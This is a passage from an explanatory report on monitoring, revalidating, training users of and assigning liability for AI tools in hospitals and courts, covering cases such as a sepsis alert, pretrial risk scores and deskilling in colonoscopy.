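| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
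| Share of alerts that seem right | 40% | 20% |
| Share of shock cases that seem caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The alert has saved 20 people from shock but looks much worse than before. If the hospital recalibrates it on the new records, it will underestimate these patients' risk. It may then stop flagging some of them, and they will miss the early treatment.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value, even though the tool hadn't changed.

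The bias can also run in the opposite direction, as when the antibiotics that doctors order after an alert count as evidence of sepsis. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of surviving. Doctors therefore don't offer them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, more of them die, and the model seems to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after launch while harming patients, and that getting worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that it is helping them.

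There are several partial remedies:

- **Hide the alert for a random selection of patients.** Their outcomes show how accurate it is without any response from staff. But once doctors rely on the alert, Ansari and colleagues point out, hiding it may put those patients at risk.
- **Track patients' outcomes instead of the alert's accuracy.** Fewer deaths are what the hospital wants, but deaths may fall because of a mild winter. They may also fail to fall because nurses ignore a perfectly accurate alert.
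- **Record what staff did after each alert.** If they nearly always gave early treatment, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, apparent inaccuracy could be a sign of success.
- **Estimate how many cases the treatment prevented and add them back.** In the example, the alert saved 2% of all patients from shock and flagged 10% of them, so the corrected share of correct alerts is 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.40.

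Ansari and colleagues propose the fourth remedy, which recovered the right answers in their simulations. In practice, analysts can't observe the 20 prevented cases, so they have to estimate them from how well the treatment works and how many more people receive it. The estimate will be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records. For now, the method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis alert that calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

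In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a kind of control chart that accounts for treatment. Their simulations explored how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse. The hospital wards that rely most on an alert may therefore be the last to learn that it has failed.

A simpler check is to count cases among patients who did not set off the alert. If the alert affects care only when it goes off, these patients' outcomes are the same with or without it. In the example, 10 of these 900 patients go into shock. If that number rose to 25, the lead would have good reason to investigate.

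### Defendants whose outcome nobody sees

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a defendant jailed until trial always appears in court, so nobody learns whether they would have returned if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it occurs wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

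Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score. Judges release 700, of whom 140 (20%) miss a hearing, and detain 300. If judges had released everyone, the share missing a hearing could have been anywhere from 14%, if all 300 had come back, to 44%, if none had. The records alone can't narrow this range.

Analysts can narrow the range of possible rates by assuming a limit on how much the detained defendants differ from the released ones, then varying that limit. If the detained defendants would have been between one and two times as likely to miss court as the released ones, the rate for the whole group is between 20% and 26%. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develop more sophisticated versions of this idea that allow for judges who respond to things that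 aren't in the data, such as a defendant's manner at the hearing. But analysts can't tell from the data whether "twice as likely" is a reasonable limit or far too low, so a panel of judges should see how the results change under different limits.

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, analysts can also study its most lenient judges, who release some defendants whom others would detain. This gives no information about defendants whom every judge detains.

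Courts face the treatment problem too. If everyone with a high risk score gets reminders and a lift to court, more of them will appear, and the score will seem to have overstated the risk.

### What revalidations of court scores have found

Several American courts have checked the Public Safety Assessment against local outcomes, with mixed results. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, found that the score for predicting missed court dates had poor validity there, while the score for predicting new arrests had fair validity. Both scores worked better for men than for women, and better for white defendants than for Native Americans, who make up about 10% of the county's population but about half of its jail population.

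The researchers recommended that the county stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, to offer voluntary help. They also wanted the county to find out how often judges override the scores, for whom and why. The county had adopted the assessment in 2018, more than six years before the report came out.

Pennington County seems to be unusual. Zottola and colleagues summarise about a dozen earlier validations elsewhere, in which all the scores were at least fair and most were good. In their own study, they could use only 4,570 of the 20,326 cases they started with. Many cases were still open, and the researchers left out 2,956 defendants with bail because the data didn't show who had paid and been released.

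New Mexico had similar trouble. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed only 10,872 of 53,268 potential cases, mainly because the jail records from most districts were unreliable. The share of defendants who appeared in court fell from 90% at the lowest score to 48.5% at the highest, so the score separated people reasonably well. It was less accurate for violent crime, but the researchers recommended that the state keep using it. They couldn't check whether it worked equally well for different racial groups, because 64.6% of the sample had no data on race or ethnicity, which a court has to start recording years before it can check for bias.

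According to Severson and colleagues, a 2021 study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found fair to good accuracy, and a 2024 study with newer data found that accuracy had stayed about the same. The later study also found that some of the factors used in the scores, especially age, had very little connection with local outcomes, which the overall figures would not have shown.

Repeating a study doesn't guarantee that anything improves. A list by NAPSA (2024), an association of pretrial agencies, shows that validations of Minnesota's tool identified racial bias or disparities in 2021 and again in 2023. The period a study covers also matters. The second validation by Sonoma County (2023) in California covers July 2020 to January 2022, and the county warns that the pandemic probably made defendants very different from usual. The results may not hold for the people who appear in court now.

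### Reading what text tools write

No later outcome shows whether an AI-written discharge summary was right, so somebody has to check it against the patient's record. A summary that omits an allergy looks normal by itself. To check an AI scribe's notes, the reviewer needs the recording of the consultation. If the hospital deletes recordings after a day, it can't audit what the scribe left out.

Reviewers should grade errors by severity, since a total counts a missing allergy the same as an awkward sentence. Poursoltan and colleagues also suggest tracking what doctors change and how long they take, because recurring edits show where to fix the prompt. In a court, software can check whether each cited case exists, but a clerk still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

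A second AI model can help decide which drafts to read. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a month and 20 contain a serious error. A screening model flags 80% of the bad summaries and 5% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a serious error | 16 | 4 |
| Other summaries | 49 | 931 |
| Time to read them at ten minutes each | About 11 hours | About 156 hours |

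Reading the 65 flagged summaries would find most of the errors with a small fraction of the work of reading all 1,000, but the hospital may then stop checking the other 935. Only four of those have serious errors, so a random sample of 150 would miss all four about half the time. Staff can test whether the screening model still works by adding summaries with known errors and counting how many it flags.

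The screening model may also miss errors in the draft because it is prone to the same ones as the model that wrote it, especially if both come from the same company. Poursoltan and colleagues treat this kind of automated evaluator as a supplement to human review. The hospital should test the screening model on local examples before using it, and again whenever either model changes.

### Reporting incidents

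Users sometimes notice problems that no dashboard measures, but they need an easy way to report them. One participant in the "responsibility vacuum" study imagined nurses noticing that a tool worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. Each nurse would see only a few such patients, months apart, so nobody would see a pattern until someone collected the reports.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 governance frameworks and found that 16 emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Some of those written for local use also asked for a way to report problems after launch. A useful report form can be short:

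- what the tool produced, and when
- what the user thinks it should have produced
- whether anyone came to harm, or could have
- what the user did next

The software should add its version number and the inputs to the report automatically, because a nurse on a night shift won't know them. Whoever receives the report then saves the evidence, decides whether the tool is safe to leave on, and looks for other people affected by the same fault. If the alert ignored one patient's blood test because the laboratory had renamed it, it has probably ignored the test for others too. The person who sent the report should also hear the outcome, or they may not report the next problem.

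In courts, defence lawyers are a good source of error reports because they have a reason to check the score. A lawyer may notice that the tool counted a dismissed charge as a conviction. The court should correct that defendant's score and then look for the same mistake in other cases.

The number of reports may rise because the tool got worse or because a training session reminded people about the reporting form, so it does not measure the error rate.

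### The "responsibility vacuum"

The study that found the broken laboratory system best explains why hospitals often neglect this work. Its researchers interviewed 21 people: ten in clinical informatics, five in law, policy or ethics, three in computer science and three clinicians. Nearly all of them knew that AI tools can get worse, yet most described occasional checks with no fixed method. The researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions that were building their own AI tools. One chief medical informatics officer said that their institution had monitored nothing five years earlier, and then began with yearly checks.

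The participants often thought that monitoring was somebody else's job. A machine-learning researcher said it wasn't part of their role and suggested that the hospital's IT team do it, but added that IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. Another participant trained junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the tools with them.

Many also doubted that clinicians could be the last safeguard, because they often lack the expertise and time to assess a model's performance. A legal expert compared relying on them to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie". Even an excellent clinician will miss more errors without other safeguards.

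The researchers argue that hospitals have reasons not to monitor their AI tools. Participants spoke of a fear of being "left behind" in AI, and a hospital that doesn't measure a tool's failures may find it easier to avoid blame for them. The point about blame is an interpretation, and 21 interviews can't show how common that motive is. The participants were all involved in academic research, so small hospitals could be quite different, and are probably worse off.

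One informatician proposed copying the rules for American hospital laboratories. Each laboratory has to check tests locally, even if they work well elsewhere, and appoint a director who can delegate the work but is the single point of contact for inspectors.

### How many hospitals check their tools

Surveys suggest that monitoring is more common than the interviews imply, though they don't show how thorough it is. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a 2024 survey of American hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI:

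| Type of check | Any models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hospitals have become more thorough. In 2023, 63% checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% checked them for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024. That figure matches the share that monitored all or most of their models and excludes hospitals that monitored only a few.

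Almost one in five respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the tools after launch. This may be the most revealing result, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. The hospitals also rated themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from glancing at a dashboard once a year to auditing 150 charts. The survey covered predictive AI, so it gives no figures for AI scribes and other text tools.

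Most hospitals (74%) said several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. They most often named a special committee (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), and least often named IT staff (41%). Several groups can catch more problems than one, but if they don't know what the others are doing, each may assume that another has checked.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local evaluation. A shared service could help them. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* found little coordinated evaluation at a national or regional level, with Catalonia as an exception. Catalonia offers evaluation as a service to the teams that use AI. The service, which is still at an early stage, also covers how to intervene if a tool's performance changes.

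### Changing, suspending and retiring a tool

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after launch, found that monitoring was more useful when teams had a way to act on warning signs. In one study it describes, the response included changing the rules for routing cases and replacing the model.

In Nebraska, NCJR, a research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, revalidated the state's pretrial tool, PRINS, in a study of 28,147 defendants. The researchers recalculated the weight of each answer using data collected after the first version came into use, and produced version 2.0. They then tested both versions for accuracy and bias, and compared them with two other scores, including the Public Safety Assessment. New weights don't solve the problem of unseen outcomes, because the new data still can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.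 A court should also test any new version on cases that were not used to set its weights, because it will naturally fit the ones that were.

The response should suit the fault. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as options, depending on the risk. If a sepsis alert fails only on the maternity ward, the hospital can turn it off there and leave it on elsewhere. If an update caused the problem, restoring the previous version may be enough. But if nobody knows the cause and patients could be harmed, it is safer to suspend the alert before investigating and have nurses check patients manually in the meantime.

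Before the alert is turned back on, the lead should explain what went wrong, show that the fix works on the cases that failed, and run the corrected version silently for long enough to be confident in it. The lead should also set a date for deciding whether to repair the tool or give it up, because otherwise it can stay suspended for years.

It can be right to retire a tool that still works. The hospital may have found a better one, the supplier may have stopped supporting it, or sepsis care may have improved so much that staff rarely learn anything new from the alert. Staff need to know when the tool will be withdrawn and what will replace it. The hospital should keep the tool's records, including its versions, settings and past outputs, because a patient may ask years later why nobody noticed that they were ill. A court needs to keep the same kinds of records in case a defendant challenges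 a decision based on an old score.

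## Education: keeping users' knowledge current

When monitoring leads a hospital to change its sepsis alert, somebody has to tell the nurses and doctors who respond to it. If they don't know that a new threshold doubles the number of alerts, they may think the software is broken and start ignoring the alerts.

### What a user has to know about one tool

General AI literacy covers things that are true of many tools, such as why a chatbot can invent a quotation. A nurse could learn all of that and still not know that her hospital's alert is unreliable before the first blood results arrive. She needs to know about this particular tool, as does a judge who uses one for legal research. The details below are made up for illustration:

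| What to know | Sepsis alert | Legal research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adult inpatients, but not the maternity ward | Finding authorities, but not proposing a ruling |
| Known failures | It often misses sepsis before the first blood results | It may cite a real case for something the case doesn't say |
| Performance here | It catches 80% of cases, and one alert in five is right | In the last audit, 6 of 150 citations didn't support the claim |
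| Present version | Version 2, with a threshold of 20 since 1 March | The model and case database of 1 March |
| How to override it | Pick a reason on the screen and carry on | Discard the result and search by hand |
| How to report a fault | The button on the alert, or the lead's phone number | The court librarian |
| How to work without it | More frequent checks of temperature and blood pressure | The ordinary legal database |

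General AI literacy is still useful. Healthcare Dive reports that in a 2023 trial, nearly 67% of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, and clinicians who don't know this are unlikely to look for bias. But Kostick-Quenet and Gerke argue in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (2022) that advice to proceed with caution is too broad for complex medical decisions. They add that nobody has established which of the many human biases doctors most need to learn about. A short list of a tool's known failures is easier to act on than general advice.

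Users can't be relied on to work out a tool's failures for themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people practised with an artificial model whose weak spots the researchers knew. Only half of them could describe those weak spots accurately afterwards, and that half did significantly better on the task.

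### From first login to refresher

Many users get very little of this. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users minimal or no formal training. One showed trainee surgeons a one-minute video. A hospital can do better with a cycle like this:

1. **Train people before they get access.** The hospital can link the training to the login, so that nobody answers alerts without it.
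2. **Check their competence.** They work through old cases, some of which contain a wrong output.
3. **Tell them about each material change.** A change is material if it could affect what a user does, such as a new threshold or a new group of patients. A new icon isn't, and a hospital that sends notices about icons will teach its staff to delete them.
4. **Run refreshers when monitoring finds a problem.** If an audit shows that one ward accepts wrong outputs, that ward needs practice on the kind of case it got wrong.
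5. **Induct new staff.** Junior doctors may change wards every few months, and agency nurses may come for one night. For them, a card with the known failures and a phone number is more realistic than a course.

### Testing for too much trust and too little

A competence check is easy to write badly. For example, if the AI tool is wrong in every case, a nurse who always overrides it gets full marks.

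*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows why a check of users should include both correct and incorrect AI outputs. In a professional dermatology task, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 44%. People who were right at first kept their answer 85% of the time when the AI disagreed, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time, so they resisted bad advice partly by resisting nearly all advice. In a similar task about art, non-experts who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

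The check also needs enough wrong outputs. Suppose a nurse passes if she catches at least four errors out of five. A nurse who normally catches only 60% of errors would pass about a third of the time. If the test had 20 errors and she had to catch at least 16, she would pass about 5% of the time. Few wards can spare nurses for a test that long, but the hospital could spread the cases over a year. It could also pool the results from each ward, which would show whether the training works even if no single nurse's score is reliable.

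### An update notice for the sepsis alert

If nobody warns users that a tool's quality has changed, they adapt slowly. In another experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the AI's advice got worse partway through the task. People's performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered.

The notice below assumes that the hospital has moved from the higher of its two possible thresholds to the lower. It has to fit on one page because a nurse may read it while walking to a patient.

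From 7 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the sepsis alert will go off at a score of 20 instead of 30. The software is the same. The old setting missed two in five patients with sepsis, while the new one missed one in five in tests on the hospital's own patients. Staff can expect about 45 alerts a week across the hospital, up from 21, and about one in five will be right, compared with one in three before. They should assess each patient who sets off an alert, as they do now, and if they don't think it is sepsis, pick a reason on the screen and carry on. The alert is least reliable before the first blood results, so staff who are worried about a patient should call a doctor even if there is no alert. If the alert stops working, they should check temperature and blood pressure every hour for patients on the watchlist and call Dr Lewis on 4417, or the senior nurse on 4420 at night. For other faults and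 questions, they can press "Report" on the alert or call the same numbers.

The notice includes a warning that there will be more false alerts, because nurses who expected a straightforward improvement would soon stop believing it. Sending the notice doesn't prove that anyone has read it. A week later, the lead could ask ten nurses what has changed, and repeat the message at shift handovers if four of them don't know.

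A research tool for judges usually has no threshold, so a notice about a new version would instead say which kinds of question it handles worse, with an example. A judge can act on "it now confuses overruled cases with distinguished ones" more easily than on an accuracy figure. If the old version had a fault, the notice should also give the dates and ask judges to recheck quotations in rulings they haven't yet issued. It should come from the panel of judges or the court library, not from a ministry, and say nothing about how anyone should rule.

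### Whether training leads to better decisions

A good trial would randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then show everyone both right and wrong advice. The best-known trials do only part of this.

The Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors whose AI course had included critical evaluation of AI output. Doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The course therefore didn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

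*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomised 60 AI-trained doctors to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Because both groups had AI education, this difference shows the benefit of access to the model, although the paper treats it as a sign of how much doctors need that education. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it, so training that made these doctors more suspicious of everything it wrote could have lowered their scores.

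Mozannar and colleagues compared non-clinicians with and without training. They looked for kinds of case in which people trusted an AI too much or too little, described each kind in plain words, and taught people the resulting rules through examples. The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when the task was to spot traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on a multiple-choice test. Perhaps people can more easily recognise the types of picture a model tends to get wrong than the types of question. If so, this sort of training may suit image-reading tools better than chatbots.

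Warnings alone don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Explanations may not help much either. In the trial reported by Healthcare Dive, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations recovered only 2.3 points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

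Reminders at the moment of decision look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT's advice alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other was a traffic light for each answer, based on three other language models' ratings of its accuracy. ChatGPT's advice contained errors in half the cases, and the cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points. The trial doesn't show which cue helped, and a green light could do harm if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke suggest a cue that doesn't depend on other models: a short checklist prompting the doctor to consider what else supports or challenges the AI's estimate.

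Knowledge and behaviour go together to some extent. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses at one Romanian hospital who knew more about the rules for AI were much more likely to use an early-warning system as the procedures required. Nurses with earlier training also followed the procedures more often, but this link weakened once the researchers allowed for what the nurses knew. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether training produced the knowledge. Careful nurses may also be more likely both to learn the rules and to follow them.

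None of these studies shows that a course by itself leads clinicians to make better decisions with AI. A hospital that wants to know whether its own course does should test staff before and after it, counting how many planted errors they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject, since a quiz about automation bias would measure neither.

### Doctors who lose a skill

Users also need to keep the skills that let them notice a mistake. Deskilling is the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a tool. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for it because doctors already record how often they find growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In COLO-DETECT, a trial in 12 English hospitals, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 48.4% to 56.6%, according to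 *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported how experienced doctors who had been using AI in colonoscopies performed without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the study, which covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change.

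This was an observational study, so the fall may have had another cause. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the doctors may have been busier. But the fall is large enough to take seriously, and the software could plausibly have caused it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on.

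Pedersen and colleagues' own trial in Norway found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Phase | Less experienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 31.9% | 28.3% |
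| With the software | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After the software | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. The later patients were older and had different symptoms, and after adjustment for these differences, the apparent lasting gain in the final figure of 36.3% almost disappeared.

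The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who still used the software for other patients in the same period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using the software. That wouldn't help a hospital that plans to keep its software, because its doctors' unaided skills would be weakest when the system failed.

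The Norwegian trial's results are also uncertain. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start and five found them more often, but these changes could be mostly luck. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. This rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, though the studies counted different kinds of growth.

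In another study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after they started using the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that doctors may have improved for other reasons during the three-year study, which could hide some deskilling.

A tool may even improve its users' skill. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied software that warned clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit, marking the most serious in red. Over time, clinicians who received the warnings made fewer of the mistakes that trigger them. The software itself assigned the colours, so some clinicians may have learned how to avoid warnings instead of how to treat patients better. Still, clinicians can learn from a tool that comments on a decision they have already made, and they have to think before they see the comment.

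### Trainees who never learn to work unaided

An experienced doctor can lose an essential skill, but a trainee may never develop it, which *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* calls "never-skilling". The paper also describes "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn the tool's mistakes, and cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

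Trainees should not necessarily be kept away from AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical novices, who learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In one, the researchers randomly assigned novices to have AI help during training, when diagnosing new cases, at both stages or at neither. Those who had help in training later diagnosed more accurately, even without AI. In the other experiment, novices who had used AI for earlier cases did better when they worked alone.

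A drawback of AI help in training was that novices who had it made more of the same errors as each other. This matters wherever a hospital relies on a second opinion. Two readers who each miss 20% of cancers will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second reading doesn't help.

Other research is less encouraging. He and colleagues cite a study in which students who got complete answers to mathematics problems from a chatbot did worse once they lost access, and another in which programmers who used AI to learn a new library were later worse at debugging. They think results may differ because people used the tools differently. Complete answers let people skip the thinking, especially if they haven't tried the problem first. Hints do less harm, and marked examples can show beginners which features matter.

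Several remedies follow from this:

- **Attempt first:** The trainee writes down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. A law clerk can outline the arguments and find the main cases before opening a chatbot.
- **Unaided sessions:** The trainee does some work without the tool, and a supervisor reviews it.
- **Practice on old cases:** The trainee reads past scans or bail files with known answers and gets feedback straight away.

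If the software helps as much as it did in COLO-DETECT, a doctor who does 40 colonoscopies a year without it to keep up their skills will find adenomas in about three fewer patients. That is hard to justify for practice alone. The loss is probably much smaller for doctors like the experienced ones in Norway, whom the software didn't help. For everyone else, recorded examinations are a safer way to practise spotting polyps, though they don't give practice in steering the camera to find them.

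Forty unaided colonoscopies also would not show whether one doctor was losing skill. At the rates in the Polish study, she would find adenomas in about 11 patients before deskilling and nine after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital would have to combine results from several doctors, or have each doctor read a larger set of old cases.

Medical schools and professional bodies have begun to teach some of this. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely, which also covers doctors' reluctance to use helpful tools. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a case with a chatbot.

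### Training for judges

Several organisations teach judges about AI. UNESCO launched a free online course on AI and the rule of law in 2022 and published a toolkit for the judiciary in 2023. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American state courts, offers guidance and webinars with the Thomson Reuters Institute. The institute's parent company, Thomson Reuters, sells AI research tools to lawyers and courts, so a court should add its own list of a product's failures to anything it learns from these materials. The National Judicial College in Nevada also teaches American judges about AI.

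Many people who work in courts have had no such training. In 2024, UNESCO published a survey of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others from 96 countries. 44% of respondents had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on it.

Published evaluations of these programmes seem to be rare, and attendance figures don't show whether judges get better at spotting invented cases. The courses also tend to teach general literacy, so a judge could finish one without learning how likely a defendant with a score of "4" is to miss a hearing in her own county.

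Research on economics training suggests that courses can change how judges decide. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied a two-week economics course that almost half of American federal judges attended, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. After attending, judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer sentences. Businesses and conservative foundations helped pay for the course.

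A course on a pretrial risk score could influence judges just as much if the teacher implied that good judges usually follow the score's recommendation. Judges should therefore control the course's content, which should explain what the score measures without setting a target for how often to follow it.

A court could test whether its course works with little extra work. If 40 new judges need training and the course holds only 20, the court can choose the first group at random. After the first group finishes and before the second starts, all 40 judges read the same old bail files, some of which contain a mistake in the tool's score. The court can then compare how many mistakes each group finds and how many correct scores each group rejects.

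## Who answers when a tool contributes to harm

Even with well-trained staff, some patients whose sepsis the alert missed will die. Their families may want an explanation, compensation or someone's dismissal, and they may blame the wrong person.

### How lifecycle duties change responsibility

Users answer mainly for what they do with individual outputs. A professional lead also answers for decisions about the tool. The deployer answers for testing, staffing and training, and the developer answers for the design and for what it told its customers. A doctor who only uses an alert has to treat her own patients with reasonable care, but if she agrees to monitor the alert, she may also be at fault for the death of a patient she never met.

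The lead may not have to pay anything herself, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence. But many American doctors aren't employees of the hospitals where they work. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether a lead owes a legal duty to every patient the alert covers, or only to the hospital that appointed her.

If the alert began to miss more cases in June and she emailed the hospital asking to suspend it, that email could protect her and count against whoever refused. If she never opened the June report, the document assigning her to read it would count against her.

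### One missed case of sepsis, four possible causes

Suppose a 62-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. He becomes feverish and confused at 2 a.m., starts antibiotics at 8 a.m. and dies two days later. The alert could have failed him in several ways:

| Cause | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Whom the family would probably sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed target | The developer trained the alert on billing codes, so cases that doctors had missed counted as healthy, and this man scored low | The developer and its clinical advisers, or the lead by asking how it defined sepsis | The hospital and the treating doctor, then the developer if its documents reveal the flaw |
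| Badly set threshold | His score reached 24, but the hospital had chosen a threshold of 30 without testing it | The lead and the medical director | The hospital and the treating doctor |
| Unnoticed drift | The laboratory renamed a blood test in March, and the alert stopped receiving the results | The data team, the lead, or laboratory staff by giving notice | The hospital and the treating doctor |
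| Untrained user | The alert went off at 2 a.m., but an agency nurse thought it was a repeat and dismissed it | The hospital by training her first, or the nurse by asking | The hospital, the nurse and perhaps her agency |

The last column changes so little because the family initially knows only that he died of sepsis in the hospital's care. The American lawyers in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* thought patients were most likely to sue doctors, whom they meet face to face, and one expected a patient to "sue everybody". Two lawyers helped design that study, and eight others analysed invented cases, such as one in which a translation tool sent private health information to an outside company.

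The lawyers thought the hospital had the most power to reduce these risks, because it chooses the product, can write performance requirements into the contract and sets the procedures doctors follow. They would also expect less diligence from a doctor whose hospital required her to use the tool than from one who chose it herself. None of their cases concerned sepsis, but the table shows the same mismatch. The treating doctor is a likely defendant in three rows but could not have prevented the alert's failure in any of them.

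He may still have been negligent for another reason. The patient was feverish and confused, and the lack of an alert doesn't excuse staff from examining him. The family could win on that point alone. The renamed blood test might then never be discovered, and the alert would keep missing other patients.

Choosing a threshold of 30 isn't necessarily negligent either, since every threshold misses some patients. If the lead had compared 20 and 30 on local patients and written down why she chose 30, the hospital would have a much better defence.

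### When a clear mistake doesn't lead to compensation

The family also has to prove that the mistake caused the death. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients like him die if treatment starts at 2 a.m., and 30 die if it starts at 8 a.m. The delay accounts for 10 of the 30 deaths, so the chance that it caused this one is about a third. Courts usually require a chance of more than half, so the hospital could owe this family nothing even if it had been careless for months. Some American states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

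Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from English cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers and couldn't prove which exposure made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. By similar reasoning, the hospital might pay a third of the usual compensation.

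The comparison is imperfect. Asbestos had certainly caused the workers' illness, whereas this man might have died anyway. Parliament also changed the rule for mesothelioma within months, making each employer liable for the full amount. But proportionate payments would give hospitals a financial reason to monitor a tool even if no single family could prove its case.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this as a metaphor for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisation behind it.

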